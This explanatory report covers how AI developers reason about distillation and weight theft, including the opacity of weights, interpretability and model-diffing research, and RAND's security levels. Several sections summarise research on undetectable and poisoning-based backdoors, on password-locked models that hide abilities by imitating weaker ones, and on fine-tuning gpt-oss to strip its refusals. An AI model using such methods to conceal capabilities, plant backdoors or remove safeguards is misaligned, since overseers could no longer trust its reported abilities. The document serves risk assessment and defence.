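# How the opacity of model weights limits what can be known about distillation and theft, and how AI developers detect and limit extraction

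## Model weights, APIs and distillation

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Almost everything it can do depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to the outputs. A rival that wants the same abilities without the expense of developing them can try to steal the weights, or it can collect outputs in bulk and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Early in 2026, all three companies accused Chinese AI firms of distilling their models without permission. It is hard to establish how much those firms gained, partly because nobody, including the developer, can determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights.

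### From weights to text

The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, according to Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). The file goes with an architecture, a much shorter description of how to arrange the numbers and what arithmetic to do with them.

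Take the prompt "She poured the tea into a". The program cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers that it looks up in the weights. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds them using its own share of the weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that by the last layer the list at the final position reflects the whole prompt. One more multiplication turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

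$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose that "cup" has a logit of 5, "mug" 3 and "bucket" 0, and ignore every other token. The softmax gives "cup" about 88%, "mug" 12% and "bucket" 0.6%. At a temperature of 2, the same logits give a flatter distribution of 69%, 25% and 6%. The program draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer.

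Many recent models generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. In this intermediate text, they try approaches and check results. They generate it token by token, through the same computation that produces the answer.

### What a customer receives

Outside developers use a model through an application programming interface (API). They send a request, and the provider runs the model on its own machines and returns a response, so the weights never leave the provider. The response normally contains the text of the answer, and any other contents vary by provider and model.

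Some APIs return token probabilities, usually as logarithms ("logprobs") and usually for a short list of the most likely tokens. APIs for reasoning models now rarely do. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a page of its API reference, says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. Customers have found out the details by trial and reported them on OpenAI's developer forum. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user says that much of the GPT-5 series returns the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but that GPT-5.1 did return some logprobs. A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says that no reasoning model from o1-preview, OpenAI's first, onward has returned them. These are users' reports about models that OpenAI has since superseded, but they show that customers can't count on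 seeing probabilities.

Developers also hide most of the reasoning trace from customers. Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation says that a response from a Claude model can include a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, and an encrypted copy of the full trace. The customer sends the encrypted copy back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue its reasoning. No setting returns the raw trace, and many models omit the summary unless the customer requests it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide describes a similar arrangement, with optional summaries and encrypted reasoning items. Google's *Gemini thinking* does too, with an encrypted signature on every reasoning step and a summary on some.

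Hidden reasoning can make up most of a model's output. In one sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. The customer pays for all of them but can read only about one in seven.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models switched to summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Providers hide the raw reasoning trace partly as a defence against distillation. They cannot withhold anything from a person who runs the weights on their own hardware. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass along the model's raw trace, which OpenAI's hosted models do not provide.

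### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. It trains a small model, the student, to respond like a larger one that is expensive to run, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the procedure in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They thought the idea had been held back because people tend to identify a network's knowledge with the values of its weights, which makes it hard to see how a network of another size could have the same knowledge. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A student can learn all or much of that mapping with weights that look nothing like the teacher's, so someone who wants to copy a model doesn't need the file containing its weights.

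With language models the work goes in three steps.

1. Choose prompts. They determine which part of the teacher's behaviour the student will see, so a company that wants a better programmer sends programming tasks.
2. Run the teacher on the prompts and store what comes back. The company may throw out some of it, for instance answers to mathematics problems that turn out to be wrong.
3. Fine-tune the student, which is usually a model that can already read and write, on the stored pairs of prompt and output. Fine-tuning means adjusting the weights in small steps so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from where the trainer wants it.

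There are two basic choices of loss, and they need different things from the teacher.

**Matching probabilities.** This is the method of Hinton and colleagues. At every position in the text the trainer compares the student's whole next-token distribution with the teacher's. Write $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p$ for the student's, $x$ for the prompt, $y_i$ for the $i$-th token of the output and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before it. The loss is

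$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_i \sum_k q(k \mid x, y_{<i}) \, \log p(k \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is smallest when the student assigns every token the probability that the teacher assigns it.

Training on the teacher's probabilities is attractive because each example carries so much information. In the tea sentence, the probabilities show the student that "cup" is the best continuation, "mug" is a good second choice and "bucket" is far behind. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that is shown a BMW. It will hardly ever choose the label "garbage truck", but it gives that label a far higher probability than "carrot", and ratios like these reveal how the classifier generalises. Because many of the probabilities are tiny, Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature in both models during training, which makes the small values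 large enough to affect what the student learns.

They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. (The comparison flatters distillation a little, since the large network had the benefit of regularisation and shifted images and the plain small one did not.)

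In a second experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the images on which they trained the student. They then raised a single number, the student's bias towards answering "3", to the value that worked best, and the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits had contained enough information about what a 3 looks like. If the teacher had returned only its best guess for each image, 3 would hardly ever have appeared among its answers.

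**Training on text.** The alternative is to treat the teacher's output as if a person had written it and to train the student to make that text likely:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

If the teacher wrote "mug", training shifts the student's weights to make "mug" more probable, and nothing in the data shows that the teacher would usually have written "cup". The loss is the ordinary one for training any language model, and the training is unusual only because the teacher wrote the data.

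If an API returns only text, a student model can be trained on that text but can't be trained to match the teacher's probabilities directly. An API that returns probabilities for the top few tokens allows approximate matching. This requires the student's vocabulary to line up with the teacher's, and the vocabularies of models from different companies often don't.

In principle, a customer could get round the restriction by sending the same prompt many times. A thousand samples of the tea sentence would contain "cup" about 880 times and "mug" about 120 times, and a student trained on all of them would end up close to the teacher's probabilities. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) gives the general form of this result, in which the loss for matching the teacher's distribution over complete outputs equals the average of the text loss over outputs sampled from the teacher.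 However, long outputs have too many variants for anyone to sample more than a small fraction of them.

In practice, students learned a lot from a small part of the teacher's probability distribution. Kim and Rush had a machine translation teacher translate the source sentences of a training set, kept one translation of each, and trained a smaller student on the results. When the teacher translated German to English by picking the most likely word at each step, the resulting translation held on average just 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Yet from English to German, students trained on the teacher's text did better than students trained to match its probabilities word by word, and from Thai to English the two did about equally well. The best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality.

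That experiment shows that withholding probabilities does not by itself prevent distillation, but two cautions apply. Kim and Rush had the teacher's weights and used its probabilities to search for a high-scoring translation, whereas an API customer gets whatever the provider's sampling produces. Translation is also a narrow task, in which good answers for different sentences are much alike.

People in the industry, too, now mostly use "distillation" to mean training on a teacher model's text. Toner told the senators that one common use of distillation today is to generate synthetic training data, which is quite different from the 2015 method. Developers combine the teacher's outputs with text from other sources in a larger pipeline.

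### Theft, extraction and distillation

News coverage tends to run these three together, and they differ in what the other party ends up holding.

Weight theft means copying the file that holds a model's weights. An employee with access to the developer's storage, or an intruder with that employee's password, copies several terabytes to a machine elsewhere and can then run or modify the model without the developer's permission. Toner calls this "non-trivial but possible". The three AI-related thefts she recounts involved other material. An attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023, Linwei Ding took confidential Google files that largely concerned its AI chips, and hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

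Model extraction is any use of a model's outputs to reproduce its behaviour, abilities or parameters, and it need not involve training. For example, a tiny model might multiply each of two inputs by its own weight, add a third number and return the total. A customer who sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) can work out all three numbers. The first total is the added number, and subtracting it from each of the other totals gives the two weights. No method this simple recovers the whole of a language model, which has billions of weights in many layers, but the example shows that outputs can be used to recover parameters as well as behaviour.

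Distillation trains a student model on another model's outputs, and it counts as extraction when those outputs come from somebody else's model. Very often they don't. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from its own larger Gemini models. A rival that distils a model gets a dataset and, after further work and expense, a student whose weights differ from the original's. Toner is emphatic that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale.

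### Authorised and adversarial distillation

The usual definitions come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) defines authorised distillation as distillation inside a company, or from an open model whose licence permits it. The developer may have access to the teacher's probabilities and internal activations. The Forum says adversarial distillation often involves covert or indirect access by malicious actors who see only outputs, and often breaks the provider's terms of use. It says its concern is safety, because the student may pick up the teacher's abilities without the provider's safeguards, though its members also have a commercial interest in preventing this.

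That definition combines how someone got access, what they intended and whether they had permission. Permission is the easiest of the three to check, and it gives a clearer definition in which distillation is adversarial when the teacher's provider has not permitted it. This does count some harmless distillation as adversarial. Academics commonly distil commercial models for research, and Toner reports that the field largely accepts this, whatever the terms of service say, as long as they are not building a competing product.

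OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each concluded that the distillation campaigns they disclosed in 2026 breached their terms of service, which Toner calls "a contractual violation". Anthropic alone counted over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts. It is less settled whether distillation could also count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Toner raises the possibility for cases where the outputs let a competitor recreate a developer's training data. Taking confidential files can be a crime, and Ding was convicted under the Economic Espionage Act in January 2026 for doing so.

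When a developer discovers adversarial distillation or a theft, its logs may show which outputs left through the API, and a forensic team may establish that a file was copied, but neither finding shows which abilities the other party gained. Detecting extraction and limiting its yield are harder because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, every method of adversarial distillation it describes also has benign uses. The requests can therefore look just like a paying customer's ordinary requests.

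## Why no one can list what a set of weights contains

The company that trained a model can look up any number in the weight file, but it can't tell from them whether the model can translate Welsh or spot a flaw in a web server. To find out, the company has to run the model and test it, as anyone else would.

Opacity means that nobody can read a model's abilities or origins off its weights, even with the file in hand. Secrecy means only that outsiders don't have the file. OpenAI ended secrecy for gpt-oss when it published the weights, but the model is as opaque as before, and people who download it still have to test it. Theft also ends secrecy for one more party, but neither the thief nor the victim can read the model's abilities or origins off the weights.

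Model weights are opaque because of how developers make the models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that tries to explain the computations inside neural networks, points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A newer survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), says much the same, that people specify the learning process but not what the model learns from it.

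Opacity limits what a developer can learn after an extraction in three ways. The developer cannot list everything its own model can do. It also cannot tell from a student's weights where the training data came from, because training adjusts the numbers without recording which example changed which number, though statistical tests of provenance can supply some evidence. Finally, no known method can determine from a set of transcripts what ability a model gains by training on them. For example, the same hundred thousand programming answers might greatly improve a weak student but do nothing for one that could already program.

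After a theft, the main problem is that no one can list what the weights contain, since the thief has all of it. After distillation, all three gaps matter. Even a perfect inventory of the teacher model would not show which parts of it had reached the student.

### The argument from opacity

The case that a developer can't say what it has lost runs as follows.

1. To assess the damage from an extraction, the developer needs an inventory of what left.
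2. The value of a model lies in its abilities, which its weights encode.
3. No method reads those abilities from the weights.
4. Tests of the model's behaviour show only the abilities that testers managed to elicit, meaning to bring out with prompts, tools or further training. They therefore give a lower bound on what the model can do.
5. So the developer cannot fully state what it lost.

If someone copies a hospital's patient database, the hospital can list everything that was taken, though it may not know what the thief will do with it. It can count the records, see which fields each one contains and write to every patient affected. A developer can count its model's weights just as exactly, but it can't use that count to list what the model can do. Abilities also have no natural units. Translating French could be one ability, or translating legal French and translating slang could be two,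 and a model may be good at tasks that nobody has thought to list.

The first premise is too strong. Accountants could estimate the loss without an inventory, for instance from the cost of training the model or the sales that went to a rival. But a government couldn't learn from either figure whether the rival's model can now find software vulnerabilities, and to answer questions like that, the developer does need to know which abilities the rival obtained. The second premise needs a smaller correction, because a model's performance depends partly on the software around it, such as the tools it can call, and a copy of the weights doesn't include that software. The argument depends mostly on the claims about reading weights and about testing.

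### Looking inside one model

Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for reverse engineering a network: break it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The first step is already difficult. A network's most obvious parts are its individual neurons, each of which contributes one number to the lists that pass from layer to layer. Researchers found that a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so a label for it explains little.

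The most popular alternative is sparse dictionary learning. It works on activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, as opposed to the weights, which stay the same for every text. Researchers train a small extra network to rewrite the activations $h$ at some layer as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction, or pattern of activation, usually called a feature. Training pushes almost all the coefficients $a_j$ to zero for any given token. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "French" or "legal language".

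Dictionaries do not capture everything in the activations, so a model performs worse when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces them. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries, its language modelling fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. In GPT-2 small, a far smaller model, reconstructions cut performance by 10% when the dictionary was trained on task-specific data and by 40% when it was trained on the full range of text. Much of the error follows a regular pattern, so the dictionaries are missing more than noise.

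The features also depend on the text that researchers ran through the model, so an ability that none of that text calls on may never show up in an inventory. For example, dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, although dictionaries trained on chats did. The method describes activations but does not explain how the weights produce them.

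Researchers have fully worked out some small cases. One tiny model, built only to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, learned to do it with a Fourier transform, a strategy the researchers understood only in retrospect. Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

### Comparing two models

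A developer might not need a full list of what a model's weights contain if it could find the differences between two models, such as a student before and after distillation. Researchers have had more success with this approach, called model diffing, than with making full lists.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report the clearest results in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that had each acquired a narrow peculiarity through fine-tuning, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, computed the differences between their activations over the first five tokens, and averaged them. Then they translated the average difference into words. For a version of Google's small Gemma 3 model trained on false baking facts, the top word was "Culinary", although the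 text had nothing to do with food.

The researchers gave these readings to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With five questions to the models, it identified the broad objective in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with fifty questions. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights and came from several families, so the result isn't limited to one family.

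The method depends heavily on the fine-tuning being narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents' average grade never rose above the mark for naming the general topic. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. A company that distils a rival's model for general ability also trains on a broad mixture, so a victim would probably learn little from the method.

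Interpretability methods are also hard to use on a rival's model in practice. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares these methods on many *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a known quirk so that they can check whether a method finds it. It finds that the strongest results generally require a reference model, and that several methods are unreliable even with one. A developer that suspects a rival of distillation seldom has the rival's weights from before the training to use as a reference, or even the weights from after it.

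A suspected student and its teacher usually have different architectures, so an investigator can't compare them by subtracting one model's activations from the other's. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary of features for both models, in which each feature has a separate direction in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use one on models with different architectures. They changed the design so that some features could belong to only one of the two models, and trained it on 100 million pairs of activations.

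The researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened its feature and a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals over copyright. They had not known about this feature beforehand, which is good evidence that the method can discover unknown features.

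The crosscoder doesn't produce an inventory, though. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features exclusive to one model captured no meaningful difference in behaviour, and that some of the interesting ones disappeared when they retrained the crosscoder from a different random start. They recommend it as a first screening and warn that a feature found in only one model does not mean the other lacks the concept. Llama, for example, presumably has some representation of the Party's positions. The researchers also make no claim about where any feature came from, which a victim of distillation would want to know.

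In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token, so the trainer needs the teacher's probabilities. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, trained a crosscoder on a student with 1.5 billion weights before distillation, the same student afterwards, and the teacher. They repeated this for three teachers. Distillation gave the student no new features. Two of the teachers had features largely specific to them, 42 in one and 30 in the other, and none of these passed to the student. Among the features the student used often, over 98% changed in frequency by less than a fifth. With one teacher, the changes clustered at words like "Wait" and "So", which set the next step in a reasoning trace.

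If that holds more widely, a student could improve a good deal by using its existing features differently, and lists of its features before and after training would look the same. The evidence comes only from small models trained on mathematics, and from one layer of each network. Yu and colleagues also mention earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on a stronger model's written solutions did add features. Such fine-tuning is closer to what a rival can do through an API.

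### A proof that some contents can stay hidden

The evidence so far shows only what researchers haven't managed yet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved something stronger about certain simple networks. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, without the bank noticing.

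Honest training produces a classifier $h$ that answers 1 or −1. The dishonest firm produces a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. Given any input $x$, the key lets the firm compute a slightly altered input $x'$ such that

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

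Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of backdoor construction. One works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. In effect, the backdoored classifier flips its answer when the input contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody can forge a signature without the key, so someone who lacks the key and can only send inputs will never find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. This guarantee does not cover someone who can examine the classifier's code.

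The other kind does cover that person, even if they have the training data, but it works only for two simple types of network: random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer of a standard type called ReLU. The firm runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the algorithm's starting random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require an efficient solution to a problem that cryptographers believe has none. For the Fourier networks, this problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, whose difficulty rests on the difficulty of lattice problems. For the ReLU networks, it is detecting a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

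An efficient method that listed everything such a network does would expose the backdoor. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no such method exists for these networks, so no efficient method can be guaranteed to work on every network. Language models have many layers, and their ordinary abilities were not hidden with cryptography, so the proof leaves open whether interpretability researchers could one day read those abilities well enough to be useful.

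*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the way a backdoor is planted affects whether a defender can reconstruct it. If an attacker plants it only by labelling training examples, some with the trigger and some without, the training procedure learns the rule for the trigger from those labels. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples can learn the rule the same way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The result doesn't apply to the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their secret enters through the random numbers. Kaneko's defender also starts with examples of the hidden behaviour, which a developer trying to list what the weights contain doesn't have, because it doesn't yet know what to look for.

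### What testing can establish

Developers mostly find out what their models can do by testing them. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability when it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself, so it could ask the model to act as a professional translator from French but couldn't include a French dictionary.

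It follows that possession is much easier to establish than its absence. Write $s(e)$ for the model's true score on a task under a way of eliciting it $e$, $E$ for all the ways that someone could reasonably try, and $T$ for those that the testers did try. Then

$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in E} s(e)$$

The left side is the test result, and the right side is what the model can do. Nobody can list $E$, so nobody knows how large the difference is.

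To study hidden abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose abilities they already knew. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights imitated one with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model without using the password.

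On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough to bring back most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations. When a weaker model supplied the demonstrations, performance stayed well below the ceiling no matter how many there were. The researchers also tried rewarding the locked model for correct answers without showing it any. This worked for programming, but in mathematics the model produced so few correct solutions that there was little to reward. Both failures would matter when testing for an ability that exceeds the testers' own, because they could not write good demonstrations of it.

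The experiment weakens the claim that tests reveal little, because a determined tester with the weights can recover a lot. But Greenblatt and colleagues could tell when they had recovered everything only because they could use the password to measure the model's full performance. The developer of an ordinary model has no such password. An ability may also be harder to recover when nobody deliberately trained it in and locked it. In a toy version of the experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

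Evaluations can miss even more abilities in larger models and on longer tasks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a provider's evaluation measures what its own prompts, surrounding software and fine-tuning budget brought out, and that a third party with better ones can bring out more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that the choice of elicitation method made much more difference than the choice of model version on certain tasks in which a model acts by itself over many steps.

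A test score gives a lower bound on a model's ability at the task the testers set, but not necessarily at the real work that the task stands for, where the score can overstate its ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of training a model always to guess, which raises its marks on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting clinical decisions.

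### Objections

After distillation through an API, the provider has every transcript and can count them and sort them by subject. This gives it a complete inventory of the text that left, which is an advantage over the victim of a theft, but the provider wants to know what the student model learned from that text. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) explains why this is hard to infer. In ordinary distillation, the student receives only the teacher's outputs and must develop its own way of doing the task. How well it does so depends on what it could already do and on how its owner trains it.

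In one experiment by Yu and colleagues, distillation alone closed 30% of the gap in mathematics between a student and its teacher. When the same student first trained on answers the teacher had written, the figure was 46%, though not all of the difference comes from the procedure, because the student had also seen more of the teacher's text by then. A provider could train its own student on the transcripts and measure the improvement. This is probably the best estimate available to it, but the rival's student may be quite different from the provider's.

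A better objection is that nobody needs a full inventory. For some decisions, a lower bound on a model's abilities is enough. Suppose a developer has to decide whether to warn a government that a stolen model could help with cyberattacks. If the model breaks into a well-defended system in a test, the developer has enough evidence to give the warning, whatever other abilities the testers missed.

It stops being enough when the developer wants to conclude that a loss was harmless. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sensibly recommends putting as much effort into elicitation as a motivated bad actor would, but concedes that a model's performance can always be improved further and that how much effort is appropriate remains an open question. The definition of possession adds to the difficulty because it leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning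 brings out, which someone with the weights can use but a customer on an ordinary API can't. The objection is therefore mostly right, and it narrows the conclusion to the claim that a developer can often establish a minimum size for the loss but seldom a maximum.

Interpretability may also improve, and in some respects it already has. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain English how fine-tuning changed it. So far this has worked in two proof-of-concept settings, one with hidden behaviours and one with new knowledge. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's logits before and after fine-tuning, on text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and detects hidden objectives in some cases where earlier methods failed.

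No current method can read a model's abilities from its weights, but a future one might do so well enough for most practical purposes. Such a method could give a developer whose weights were stolen something like an inventory of what was taken, because the developer still has its own copy. It would help less against distillation, because the developer would also need to apply it to the student model, whose weights are on the rival's servers.

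## What a thief gets with a complete copy of the weights

Someone who copies a weight file has exactly what the developer has. The weights are opaque, so what the thief can do with them remains uncertain.

### What the file gives and what it leaves out

A thief who has the weights needs little else to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, says the thief would need suitable hardware and the model's architecture, which they might infer from the structure of the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $5,000 for a billion. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are old now, but using a model is still far cheaper than developing one.

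The thief can use the model without limit, because no provider can close the account or read the logs. The provider's filters and monitoring stay on its own servers, and the thief can train away the refusals built into the weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls safeguards on openly published models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The same should be true of safeguards on stolen models.

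The thief can also train the model further for other purposes, or distil it into a smaller one by matching its probabilities, which few API customers can do.

The file does not include the training data, the training code, or the software that serves the model efficiently to millions of people. It also leaves out most of the know-how for building models, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes as spread across source code, documents, conversations, experimental systems and people's expertise. A thief who wants to build the next model would have to obtain that know-how separately or work it out. The stolen copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft while the developer releases better models. The weights are therefore worth more to someone who wants to use a strong model now than to someone who wants to learn how to make one.

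### Testing the copy that stays behind

After a theft, the developer can test its own copy of the weights for as long as it likes, and anything the tests find is also in the thief's copy. A developer whose model was distilled has no copy of the student model to test.

The tests still give only a lower bound on the model's abilities, and the thief's copy no longer matches the developer's model once the thief trains it further. The developer therefore has to estimate what the thief could turn the model into. OpenAI made such an estimate for gpt-oss in 2025, before it published the weights. Its study also applies to theft, because anyone who downloads published weights can do with them what a thief can do with stolen ones.

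In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with skilled staff, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers then took the adversary's role and trained a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, using OpenAI's best internal methods of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

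The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

In biology, the model learned to use a web browser while reasoning and practised on specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. The released model scored about 0% on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. A tester who only questioned the released model would have missed this ability.

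The fine-tuned model was worse at finding errors in protocols and still scored below the experts despite the extra training. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, by one point on one of the four internal biology benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are contest puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system. Its score on a separate set written for professionals improved slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a complete attack, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of the failures had little to do with cybersecurity. For example, the model managed its time badly or abandoned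 promising approaches too soon.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it could try each one 367 times. An intruder on a live system could hardly make that many attempts without being noticed, but someone looking for flaws in published code could. The same weights can therefore pose different risks depending on how the holder uses them.

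OpenAI uses the label "High" for models that could, among other things, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach this level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

This is much better evidence than a test of the released model, but it is still only a lower bound on what a thief could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and that the software around the model was basic. They did not restore the hazardous biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, although a comparison with another OpenAI model suggested that the filtering made little difference. A state or a rival AI company might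 have more money and expertise than the imagined adversary. It would also keep the file, so it could try again a year later with better methods.

The decision to publish gpt-oss rested partly on a comparison with models that anyone could already download. On most of the biology benchmarks, at least one of those models scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. Such a comparison would not reassure a developer whose stolen model was well ahead of every public one.

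### Security levels

RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, remains the usual reference on preventing weight theft. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights; log who accesses them |
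| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep the weights on servers and off laptops; hire outsiders to test the defences |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Let staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying; plant decoys to expose intruders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations | Limit outbound data in hardware; build four independent layers of security |
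| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Cut stored weights off from outside networks; build eight independent layers |

Some of these measures prevent copying. Others, such as access logs and decoys, help the developer notice it, which is otherwise difficult because copying a file leaves the original in place.

The levels are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also argued about how many employees should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND said in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5.

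The framework is still in use, and in July 2026 RAND added five similar levels for protecting algorithmic know-how, after identifying 44 ways an attacker might obtain it. A group called the SL5 Task Force is working on a version of SL5 that companies could adopt as a standard, according to the newsletter post *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

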